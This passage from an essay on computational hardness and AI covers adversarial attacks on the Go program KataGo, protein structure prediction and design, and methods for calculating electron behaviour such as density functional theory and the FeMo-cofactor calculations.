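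Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% with ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

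The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This estimate comes with no check comparable to a tour solver's lower bound, which would expose a bad tour. Proving the estimate right or wrong would require solving the rest of the game.

Humans could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

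KataGo's record shows that it is superhuman in the kinds of positions that arise in normal games, but not that it plays well in every position it could face. An opponent can look for the positions it plays worst, so Roughgarden's remark that it is paranoid to expect nature to pick the worst input doesn't apply here. Other programs have milder weaknesses. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used reinforcement learning to produce chess positions in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found rare patterns that were misjudged by programs designed to work out whether a group of stones can survive.

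### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its practice games from them. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training made it effective again. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and its adversary for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In each case they trained a new adversary against the result:

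| Program attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
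| New Go program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used some form of ring, and a human expert could reproduce several of them. *Beyond the Board* reports that the win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness in that version. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used the superko rule to prevent recapture, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

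The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. One new adversary won 81% of games against the version trained for nine rounds when that version used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network that evaluated rings much more accurately, though Tseng and colleagues say this design is still vulnerable.

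KataGo's lead developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. The transformer's losses count against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to attack them, so training rarely reveals the mistake. They suggest training against many more attacks, of more varied kinds, but finding them would take a lot of computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

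## Protein structure prediction and design

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, such as digesting food or carrying oxygen. Structure prediction is working out the shape from the order of the amino acids, and protein design is finding a chain that will fold into a chosen shape or do a chosen job. Both tasks are NP-hard in simplified models, and Ramez Naam has cited folding as a barrier to powerful AI. But in 2020 a neural network predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. Designers now routinely make working proteins that never existed in nature.

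### Levinthal's count

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its shape by trying every possible shape. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives a standard version of the calculation. If each of 100 bonds between amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years, but real proteins often fold in seconds or less.

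Levinthal's own explanation, according to the review *Protein Structure Prediction*, was that nearby amino acids form stable local structures, which guide the rest of the chain. Zwanzig and colleagues calculated how little guidance would be enough. In their model each bond is either right or wrong, there are two ways to be wrong, and bonds change independently of one another. A wrong bond costs an energy U. The average time until all N bonds are right at once is roughly

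(1 + K)ᴺ / (N × k₀), with K = 2e^(−U/kT),

where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion and k₀ is the rate at which right bonds go wrong. If wrong bonds correct themselves a billion times a second, the formula gives these times for 100 bonds:

| Energy cost of a wrong bond | 1 + K | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 × 10²⁸ years |
| 1 kT | 1.74 | about 400,000 years |
| 2 kT | 1.27 | about 1 second |
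| 3 kT | 1.10 | about 1 microsecond |

This explains how a chain could reach its folded shape, but not how it stays there. With an energy penalty of 2 kT for each wrong bond, about a fifth of the model's bonds are wrong at any moment, and all 100 are right only 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the time.

A folding funnel is an energy landscape in which energy tends to fall as the chain nears its folded shape. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* credits this idea with resolving Levinthal's paradox. *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) argues that a funnel alone is not enough, because proteins still fold when the folded and unfolded states are equally stable.

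In their account, a small folded core forms and grows. Each amino acid that joins it loses freedom of movement, which costs free energy, and gains attractive contacts, which pay the cost back. Amino acids on the core's surface have only some of their contacts, so the unpaid cost depends on the surface area between the folded and unfolded parts. For a chain of L amino acids, that area grows as L^(2/3), and the folding time is about

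10 nanoseconds × exp(c × L^(2/3)),

where c runs from 0.5 for simple folds to 1.5 for those with many protruding loops. With 100 amino acids, the range is from half a millisecond to 12 days. Conditions in which the folded state is clearly more stable can cut these times by up to five orders of magnitude.

The folding time predicted by the formula still grows faster than any polynomial in the chain's length. At 500 amino acids, even the simplest folds would take more than five days at equal stability. Ivankov and Finkelstein note that single folded units larger than this are not found in nature, and neither are somewhat smaller ones with very complicated folds. Longer proteins consist of several units, called domains, that fold more or less separately. Real proteins are therefore the chains that do fold quickly, and they don't show that every chain would.

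Some proteins never reach their most stable state. Alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme, is less stable folded than unfolded, and without a helper segment it would take over a thousand years to fold. The helper speeds up folding, and a high energy barrier then keeps the enzyme from unfolding.

### Lattice models

The hardness proofs apply to algorithms that look for the lowest-energy shape. The most studied setting is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model, which the biophysicist Ken Dill introduced in 1985. Each amino acid becomes a bead on a square or cubic grid, either H (water-avoiding) or P (water-attracting), and the chain may not cross itself. Each pair of H beads that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain lowers the energy by one. *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the chain HPPH as the smallest interesting example. Its energy is 0 when it is stretched out and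 −1 when it is bent into a square, because the two H ends then touch.

In *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein*, Unger and Moult (1993) proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in one lattice model, and suggested that natural folding is not a search for the lowest energy. In 1998 two teams proved that the problem is also NP-hard on square and cubic grids, one team for each grid.

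An earlier proof, in Ngo and Marks's *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* (1991), is easier to picture. It starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Ngo and Marks turn each number into a straight segment of that length in an idealised carbon chain, with hinges between the segments. Each segment can point in one of two directions, and the chain can connect two given endpoints only if the lengths pointing each way are equal. For the numbers 1, 3 and 2, the chain fits with the 3 pointing one way and the 1 and 2 the other.

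This proof has a weakness, because it measures a problem's size by the number of hinges rather than the length of the chain. Partition is hard only when the numbers are enormous. If they are small enough for someone to build the chain, a program can solve Partition by listing every sum that the first number can make, then the first two, and so on, in time polynomial in the chain's length. The 1998 proofs don't have this weakness.

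Ngo and Marks also warn against treating Levinthal's count as a proof of hardness. A road network can have exponentially many routes, yet a fast algorithm can find one that uses every road exactly once.

*Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* (Hart and Istrail, 1995) shows that approximation is possible in the HP model. Beads along a chain alternate between the black and white squares of a chessboard, so an H in an odd position can touch only an H in an even position. On a flat grid each bead has two free neighbours (the ends have three), so if X is the number of H beads of the rarer kind (odd or even), there can be at most about 2X contacts. The algorithm bends the chain once, like a hairpin, at a point that leaves at least half of the odd H beads on one side and half of the even ones on the other. It then lines them up to make about X/2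 contacts, a quarter of that limit. A more elaborate version guarantees three eighths in three dimensions. But a fold with three eighths of the best energy may look nothing like the best fold, so the guarantee is of little use to a biologist who wants the shape.

The HP model leaves out most of the chemistry, including 18 of the 20 kinds of amino acid, the side chains and all angles except 90 and 180 degrees. It also allows any sequence, and only 6,349 of the 262,144 HP chains with 18 beads have a single best fold on the square grid, whereas most natural proteins that biologists have studied settle into one main shape. Ngo and Marks concluded that a fast method would have to use properties of proteins that their artificial chains lack.

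### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, relies heavily on one such property, which is that natural proteins have relatives. It works in five steps:

1. A program searches databases for similar sequences, often the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table with one row per sequence and one column per position.
2. The network looks for columns that change together. Suppose position 20 usually has a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, but in some species the charges are swapped. The two positions probably touch, because a change in one would have weakened the protein until the other changed too.
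3. The network keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, and passes information between the two tables through 48 blocks of layers. It compares pairs in threes, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. Another part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose piece, moves and rotates the pieces into place, and outputs coordinates for the atoms. The result then goes back through the network several times for refinement.
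5. The network gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures, and on the network's own confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. AlphaFold 2 never explicitly searches for the lowest-energy shape.

AlphaFold 2 was tested in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, though people still disagreed about how much of the problem AI had solved (Harvard Medicine, 2024). Part of the disagreement is over the term "protein folding", which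 people use for many problems besides structure prediction (*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*). For example, AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which it folds.

### Newer models and their limits

The assessors of the 2024 contest reported that entrants had predicted the overall fold of every domain correctly. AlphaFold 3, released the same year, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Researchers have since concentrated on harder questions.

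AlphaFold 2 was substantially less accurate on proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences. Some newer predictors take only the protein's own sequence as input and use a language model trained on millions of other sequences, but they also tend to do worse on proteins unlike any in their training data.

Many proteins also take more than one shape. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 and 3 on proteins that switch between two folds. In more than 280,000 predictions, the models produced both folds for 35% of the proteins whose structures had probably been in the training data. For proteins outside it, they succeeded with one out of seven. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates a range of shapes instead of one. Its developers trained it on physical simulations and stability measurements as well as static structures.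 They reported errors of around 1 kilocalorie per mole in the relative stability of different shapes, close to experimental accuracy.

AlphaFold 2 often predicts a protein's usual shape even when a single mutation would stop it from folding. Marina Pak and colleagues found in 2023 that changes in AlphaFold 2's confidence score had little or no correlation with measured changes in stability. The same year, John McBride and colleagues found that the small local shifts it predicts after a mutation tend to match those in real structures. Its predictions therefore capture some effects of mutations, but they don't reliably show whether the protein still folds.

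On a standard test of how small molecules bind to proteins, AlphaFold 3 placed about three quarters of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position. The older program Vina managed about half, even though it was given the protein's true structure. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues assembled about 2,600 newer complexes of proteins and small molecules and sorted them by similarity to the training data. AlphaFold 3 and competing models did well on complexes similar to that data and much worse on dissimilar ones. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, reported that its unreleased successor to AlphaFold 3 was more than twice as accurate on the hardest part of this newer test.

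In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether these models have learned physics or only which structures resemble each other. They used an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, and replaced every amino acid lining the binding site with glycine, the smallest one. This removed most of what holds ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put the ATP in the site. The models still tended to place ATP there even when the researchers filled the space with bulky amino acids.

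An earlier experiment provides contrary evidence. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures of varying quality but no related sequences, and its confidence scores ranked the candidates very well. They proposed that the network had learned something like an energy function for judging shapes, and needed the related sequences mainly to find a promising starting point. The two results are compatible, because a model can judge the packing of a single protein well and still rely on familiar examples when predicting where a drug will bind.

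### Designing new proteins

In 2002 Niles Pierce and Erik Winfree proved that a standard version of protein design is NP-hard. The designer fixes the path of the chain, then chooses an amino acid and a side-chain orientation at every position. The choices at each pair of positions have an energy, and the aim is to minimize the total.

The conversion of 3-SAT into friendship networks, described earlier, shows why this is hard. In the protein version, each position stands for a clause, and each amino acid permitted there stands for one of that clause's terms. A pair of choices has an energy of 1 if the terms contradict each other, and 0 otherwise. A sequence with a total energy of 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Real amino acids can't have arbitrary pair energies, however, and Pierce and Winfree stressed that their result describes the worst case.

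Protein designers had already solved useful instances exactly. In 1997 Bassil Dahiyat and Stephen Mayo designed a 28-position protein from 1.9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences. They used dead-end elimination, which discards a choice if some alternative at the same position gives a lower energy whatever the other positions contain. When they made the protein, it folded as intended.

Recent methods don't look for the exact optimum. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, generates a backbone by starting from random positions and removing the noise step by step. Another network proposes sequences for the backbone, and a structure predictor rejects those it does not expect to fold correctly. BindCraft, from a team led by researchers in Lausanne, runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse, adjusting a sequence until the network predicts that it will bind the target. Chai-2, from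 the company Chai Discovery, designs antibodies among other things. The table compares them with a 2022 study by Longxing Cao and colleagues, who used the older physics-based program Rosetta:

| Method | Designs tested per target | Share that bound the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta, 2022 | 15,000 to 100,000 | Usually below 1% |
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | Fewer than 100 | 19% |
| BindCraft, 2025 | Usually a few dozen at most | 46% on average |
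| Chai-2, 2025 (antibodies) | Up to 20 | 16% |

The teams chose different targets and counted success differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Chai-2 found at least one working antibody for half of its 52 targets.

The hardness proof applies to finding the lowest-energy sequence for a given backbone. These designers can choose a backbone that is easy to build, and many sequences will do. If one success is enough, they can test 20 candidates in a laboratory. The lowest-energy sequence wouldn't necessarily be the best choice, because it might have an even lower energy in some other shape.

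### Yudkowsky's forecast and its critics

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described a superintelligence that solves protein folding as a step toward building molecular machines. He has since said that people doubted at the time whether the problem was solvable, and that AlphaFold 2 then solved it with far less than superintelligence. But by his own account, his original claim covered only proteins chosen because they fold predictably, not natural proteins in general.

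Yudkowsky's main argument is that natural selection could not have improved proteins a little at a time if folding worked like a secure hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one letter gives an unrelated output. Every mutation would then produce an unrelated shape. Since natural selection did improve proteins this way, the relation between sequence and shape must be fairly regular.

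Yudkowsky has also argued that nothing that physically happens on Earth can be NP-hard, so if a protein's lowest-energy shape is too hard to find, the protein will end up in another one. Other forum users objected that NP-hardness describes how a problem scales, not a single event, and that nature can solve small or moderate instances without new physics. The objection is sound. Under Ivankov and Finkelstein's formula, chains of 100 amino acids can reach their most stable shape, but very large and tangled chains in practice cannot.

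In 2025 milanrosko, a user of the forum LessWrong, disputed the evolutionary argument. Evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success sets no useful limit on the computation needed. It also left behind a small, highly structured set of proteins, which AlphaFold learned from enormous amounts of data. In milanrosko's view, AlphaFold's success shows that natural proteins are predictable given those data, not that folding is easy in general, and a model trained on them is bound to fail outside the set.

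The main reply was that no theorem makes the problem intractable as soon as one adds proteins that evolution never produced. milanrosko answered that the argument did not depend on NP-hardness. The concern was that as the set of proteins grows, its variety can increase without limit, and what the model has learned may no longer apply. That is possible, but it doesn't show that the model must fail on any particular larger set. milanrosko also claimed that folding on a lattice can simulate any computation, so some cases might run forever. This can't be true of predicting the best fold of a given chain, because a finite chain has finitely many shapes on a lattice and a computer could in principle check them all.

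Machines can now predict the shapes of most natural protein domains, which settles the narrowest question in Yudkowsky's favour, and they managed it sooner than the 2008 argument required. The evidence also supports the critic on how they did it, because AlphaFold 2 needed related sequences and a large archive of structures, and its successors perform worse on complexes unlike those in their training data. The evolutionary argument gave a good reason to think folding was not like a secure hash, but nobody could have used it in 2008 to estimate how much data or computing power a solution would take.

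Designed proteins are a better test of the rest of the dispute, because evolution did not produce them. Many fold almost exactly as the models predict, so a model trained on natural proteins can work on others too. But designers favour stable, regular shapes and discard sequences with low-confidence predictions, so the successes come from another carefully selected set. This fits the 2008 claim about proteins chosen to fold predictably fairly well. Nobody has tested the models in the same way on random sequences, most of which probably have no single shape to predict.

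Some readers also objected that AlphaFold 2 could not be used to invent proteins. Yudkowsky agreed that it had not solved the full problem in that sense, since nobody could specify a chemical function and get a protein that performed it. Protein designers have since come closer. In 2025 Baker's group reported that it had designed enzymes that split a reactive test molecule about as efficiently as a typical natural enzyme acts on its own target, though most reactions chemists want enzymes for are harder.

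## Calculating the behaviour of electrons in molecules and materials

AlphaFold 2 learned protein shapes from examples, without calculating what a protein's electrons do. Chemists often have no such examples, because they are studying a drug or battery material that nobody has made. They can try to calculate its properties from its electrons, which hold the atoms together and determine how a molecule reacts and what light a material absorbs. Physicists have known the equation that describes this behaviour since 1926, but every known exact method for solving it on ordinary computers takes exponential time. The general problem is hard in the worst case even for quantum computers. Chemists therefore rely on approximations, which range from fast and rough to slow and very accurate.

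### The exact equation

The Schrödinger equation is HΨ = EΨ. H represents the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the atomic nuclei and their repulsion from one another. Ψ, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons, and the square of that number's size gives the probability of that arrangement. E is the total energy. Most calculations are for the ground state, the solution with the lowest energy.

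The repulsion makes the equation hard because we can't solve for one electron at a time. Suppose we divide space into a grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. The wavefunction of one electron is then a list of 1,000 numbers. For two electrons, the list has a million numbers, because where one electron is likely to be depends on where the other is. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so their wavefunction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are identical, so many of these numbers repeat, but more than 10⁵⁰ different ones remain.

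### What the hardness proofs cover

QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, contains the problems whose solutions a quantum computer can check quickly, where a solution may itself be a quantum state. A QMA-hard problem is at least as hard as any of these in the worst case, so most experts expect no quantum computer can solve every instance quickly.

In *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007), Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that finding the ground-state energy of interacting electrons is QMA-hard. Their proof places the electrons in a magnetic field that can differ at every site, and encodes the hard problem in the pattern of the field. Real molecules have no such field. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) removes the field and encodes the hard problem in the orbitals, which are the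 functions a chemist chooses to describe where each electron can be. A chemist would have no reason to choose the orbitals this proof needs.

*The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) argues that such worst-case results show that a limit exists, but not how far away it is.

### Density functional theory

Most calculations on molecules and materials avoid computing the wavefunction by using density functional theory, or DFT. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space, alone determines the ground-state energy. On the grid above, the density of table salt takes 1,000 numbers, compared with 10⁸⁴ for the wavefunction.

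A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham made the idea practical by imagining electrons that don't repel one another but have the same density as the real ones. The energy is then

E = energy of motion of the imaginary electrons + attraction to the nuclei + average repulsion + E_xc.

Computers can calculate the first three terms. E_xc, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else, including the way electrons avoid one another. It is a small part of the total, but nobody has a practical formula for it. With some approximation for E_xc, a calculation runs in a loop:

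1. Guess the density.
2. Work out the forces that this density exerts on a single electron.
3. Solve the equation for each imaginary electron separately, which gives a new density.
4. Repeat with the new density until it stops changing.

The cost grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of electrons.

The difficulty now lies in computing E_xc. Schuch and Verstraete showed that anyone who could evaluate the exact formula quickly could also find the ground-state energy in their QMA-hard problem, because the remaining search over densities is easy. Evaluating the exact formula must therefore be QMA-hard too. As of 2021, it was not known whether this is still hard for ground-state densities of ordinary electrons without the magnetic field.

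The simplest approximation is the local density approximation, or LDA. It treats the electrons at each point as if they were part of a uniform gas with the same density ρ. For the exchange part of the energy, this gives

E_x = −0.739 × ∫ ρ^(4/3),

in the units physicists use for atoms. More elaborate approximations also use how quickly the density changes from point to point, or information about the imaginary electrons' orbitals. Chemists call the sequence Jacob's ladder, with perfect accuracy as heaven.

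Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, compared several rungs on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of energies for molecules made mostly of the lighter, simpler elements. The errors are weighted averages in kilocalories per mole:

| Method | Growth in cost | Error |
|---|---|---|
| revPBE (density and its slope) | N³ | 8.35 |
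| B97M-V (adds the energy of motion at each point) | N³ | 5.56 |
| ωB97M-V (hybrid, adds exchange calculated from orbitals) | N⁴ | 3.23 |
| Skala (neural network) | N³ | 2.80 |
| Coupled cluster, for comparison | N⁷ | About 1 or less on simple molecules |
| Exact solution | Exponential | 0 |

Chemists call an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole "chemical accuracy". At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole changes it about a hundredfold.

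### The band-gap argument

In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued that computing time would limit even a superintelligence, using the band gap of solids as an example. The band gap is the range of energies that electrons in a semiconductor cannot have, and its size determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asked how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any new material to within 1%.

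One option is LDA. Another is GW, a more accurate method that calculates the energy of adding or removing an electron while the other electrons partly screen its repulsion. titotal assumed that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, that its cost grows as N³, and that the cost of GW grows as N⁴:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
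| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

GW is impractical at the largest size even though it takes polynomial time.

LDA often underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more. In a comparison from 2006, a quick version of GW still missed some by 20% or more. Full GW was often very close, but it was wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that no current method could guarantee 1%, however long it ran. (This was the first step in a broader case against plans that require a superintelligence to predict many things correctly in a row.)

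The claim about the guarantee still appears to be right, because no practical calculation limits the error in a band gap the way Concorde's lower bound limits how far a tour can be from the shortest. Better formulas for E_xc won't necessarily remove the error. In Kohn and Sham's original scheme, even the exact formula would give the imaginary electrons an energy gap that differs from the real one.

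The running times are less certain, because they depend on the algorithm. In 2016 Peitao Liu and colleagues published a version of GW whose running time grows as N³. If it also took 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take 190 years for 10,000. titotal is right that there is a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, but we can't work out where that limit is from the errors of LDA and GW or from the QMA-hardness proofs.

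Many users also don't need accuracy to within 1%. As titotal explains, a researcher with thousands of candidate materials can use a rough method to discard 90% of them, apply a slower method to the rest and make only the few that pass. A real sample's band gap depends partly on its temperature and impurities, so even a perfect calculation for a pure crystal could be wrong for the sample.

### Learned density functionals

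titotal thought machine learning might improve the approximation for E_xc, and it has. Skala, from Microsoft, multiplies the LDA exchange formula at each point by a factor that a neural network computes. The network reads the usual information about the density at that point and also exchanges information with other points around the same atom. Its developers trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from methods more accurate than DFT.

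On 32 of the 55 sets in GMTKN55, Skala was the most accurate of the eight methods that Luise and colleagues compared. On a graphics processor, it took at most 30% longer than a conventional formula from the N³ rungs, while hybrids took three to six times as long as Skala. Some formulas that are partly neural networks and need more computation than Skala have reached errors as low as 2.47 kilocalories per mole, but their developers trained them on parts of GMTKN55.

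Skala is less accurate where electrons interact in more complicated ways. Luise and colleagues tested it on the energy needed to break 200 small molecules into atoms. The average error was 0.92 for the 183 molecules that a single arrangement of electrons in orbitals describes well, and 1.23 for all 200, which implies about 4.6 for the other 17. On a test of whether a method wrongly makes an electron repel itself, Skala's error was 12.7, compared with 8.7 for one of the older hybrids. Skala is only about as accurate as established formulas on compounds of transition metals such as iron, for which its training data contained little more than single atoms. Accurate data for strongly interacting electrons are hard to produce because the methods that supply them are also less reliable there.

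### Force fields and neural wavefunctions

Machine-learned force fields leave out the electrons and use the positions of the atoms to predict the energy and the force on each atom. This makes it possible to simulate thousands of atoms over millions of time steps. In 2022, a force field called MACE predicted the energies of distorted aspirin molecules to within about 0.05 kilocalories per mole of the DFT values it was trained to reproduce, but those values can themselves be wrong by several kilocalories per mole. titotal made the same objection to learning from DFT. Skala avoids this problem by learning from more accurate methods, and Luise and colleagues suggest using it to generate better training data for force fields.

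Force fields also fail in ways that average errors don't reveal. In 2022 Xiang Fu and colleagues found that some models with small force errors still produced unstable simulations in which molecules flew apart. In 2024 Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three general-purpose force fields for materials underestimated how strongly atoms resist being moved far from their usual positions. The training data overrepresented atoms near those positions.

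A neural wavefunction is a network that takes the positions of all the electrons and outputs the value of Ψ. It needs no training data. The true ground state has the lowest energy of any wavefunction, so training can adjust the network to lower the energy. In 2024 DeepMind researchers used one to calculate the excited states of a pair of carbon atoms, with an average error of about 0.1 kilocalories per mole. But the computation needed rises steeply with the size of the system, and most calculations that include every electron have involved fewer than about 100 electrons.

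The energy of any trial wavefunction is an upper bound on the ground-state energy. But chemists rarely have a useful lower bound, so they can't calculate an optimality gap. Instead, they check whether methods that make different approximations agree.

### The nitrogenase cofactor

Nitrogenase is a bacterial enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which plants can use. The reaction happens at the iron-molybdenum cofactor, or FeMo-co, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon. In 2017 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere proposed FeMo-co as a problem for future quantum computers, and it became the standard example of a chemistry problem that ordinary computers could not solve.

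Their model let electrons occupy 54 orbitals. Garnet Chan's chemistry group at the California Institute of Technology solved it in a few hours on a laptop, Chan recalls in *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026). The model had accidentally left out the unpaired electrons that make the cofactor difficult. Each iron atom in the real cofactor has four or five of them, but the model's ground state had none. In 2019 the group published a more realistic model with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which most later quantum-computing estimates have used. Previous attempts to solve that model had errors of around 60 kilocalories per mole.

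Zhai, Li and colleagues estimated the ground-state energy of a model of the FeMo-cofactor to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (January 2026). They realised that the cofactor has many competing states, each fairly simple. Each iron atom's unpaired electrons act together like a small magnet that points up or down, and there are 35 ways for three of the seven magnets to point opposite to the other four. For each of these, there are 18 ways to choose which three iron atoms hold an extra electron, and each extra electron can go into any of five orbitals. This gives 35 × 18 × 5³ = 78,750 starting points for the calculation.

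Zhai and colleagues ran a calculation that needed little computing power from each starting point, kept the best 840 results and ranked them again with more accurate methods. Only three candidates reached the final stage, where the team used two methods with different weaknesses. Coupled cluster starts from one arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections for groups of electrons that move together, in this case up to four at a time. The density matrix renormalization group, or DMRG, places the orbitals in a chain and limits how much information can pass between neighbouring parts of the chain. Raising the limit improves the answer. For one candidate, the two methods' estimates differed by about 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

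Both figures are extrapolations, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory supports the formulas they used. The lowest energy they could strictly guarantee as an upper bound was 8.76 kilocalories per mole above the estimate. They also worked out how long the calculations would take on Frontier, an American supercomputer, if it ran at full efficiency:

| Calculation | Time |
|---|---|
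| DMRG with extrapolation | 46 seconds |
| DMRG without extrapolation | 22.9 hours |
| Quantum computer, from a separate estimate | 8.6 hours |

In November 2026 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputing applications, for another calculation of the cofactor (Swayne, 2026, *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*). *USTC Joint Team Wins Supercomputing Award* (Hefei Evening News, 2026) reports that the calculation took 105 minutes, about a fifth of the best estimate for a quantum computer. The team used a neural wavefunction (Yicai, 2026, *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破*).

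Knowing the ground state is only a first step towards understanding how the enzyme works. Daniel Suess, a chemist at MIT who studies nitrogenase, said in Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026) that researchers had so far described only the enzyme's resting state. The reaction probably has eight intermediate steps, and chemists need the energy differences between them. *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the prize-winning team has begun to calculate some of these intermediates.

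### Whether quantum computers will have an exponential advantage

The main quantum method for finding a ground-state energy is phase estimation. It prepares an approximation of the ground state and measures its energy. The measurement gives the ground-state energy with probability S², where S is the overlap between the prepared state and the ground state, so it takes about 1/S² attempts on average. Each attempt takes polynomial time, whereas exact classical methods take exponential time. *From Promise to Practice* (2026) notes that the often-cited exponential advantage comes from this comparison.

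Chemists don't normally use exact classical methods, though. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argued that an exponential quantum advantage requires both that a good starting state is easy to find and that getting from there to the answer is exponentially hard for the best classical heuristics. The paper found no evidence that this combination is common in chemistry. For long hydrocarbon chains, the computation needed by a version of coupled cluster that exploits the weak influence of distant electrons grows only in proportion to the length of the chain, with a constant error per carbon atom.

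The cofactor shows how the two requirements conflict. In 2022 Lee and colleagues calculated that the best simple starting state they could find had an S² of about 10⁻⁷, which would require about ten million attempts. The search by Zhai and colleagues found a much better one, with an S of about 0.45 counting all states within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the ground state. It would require only a few attempts, but the same search also led to the classical solution. Chan adds that chemistry doesn't offer ever larger instances of this problem, since no known enzyme cofactor contains more transition metal atoms.

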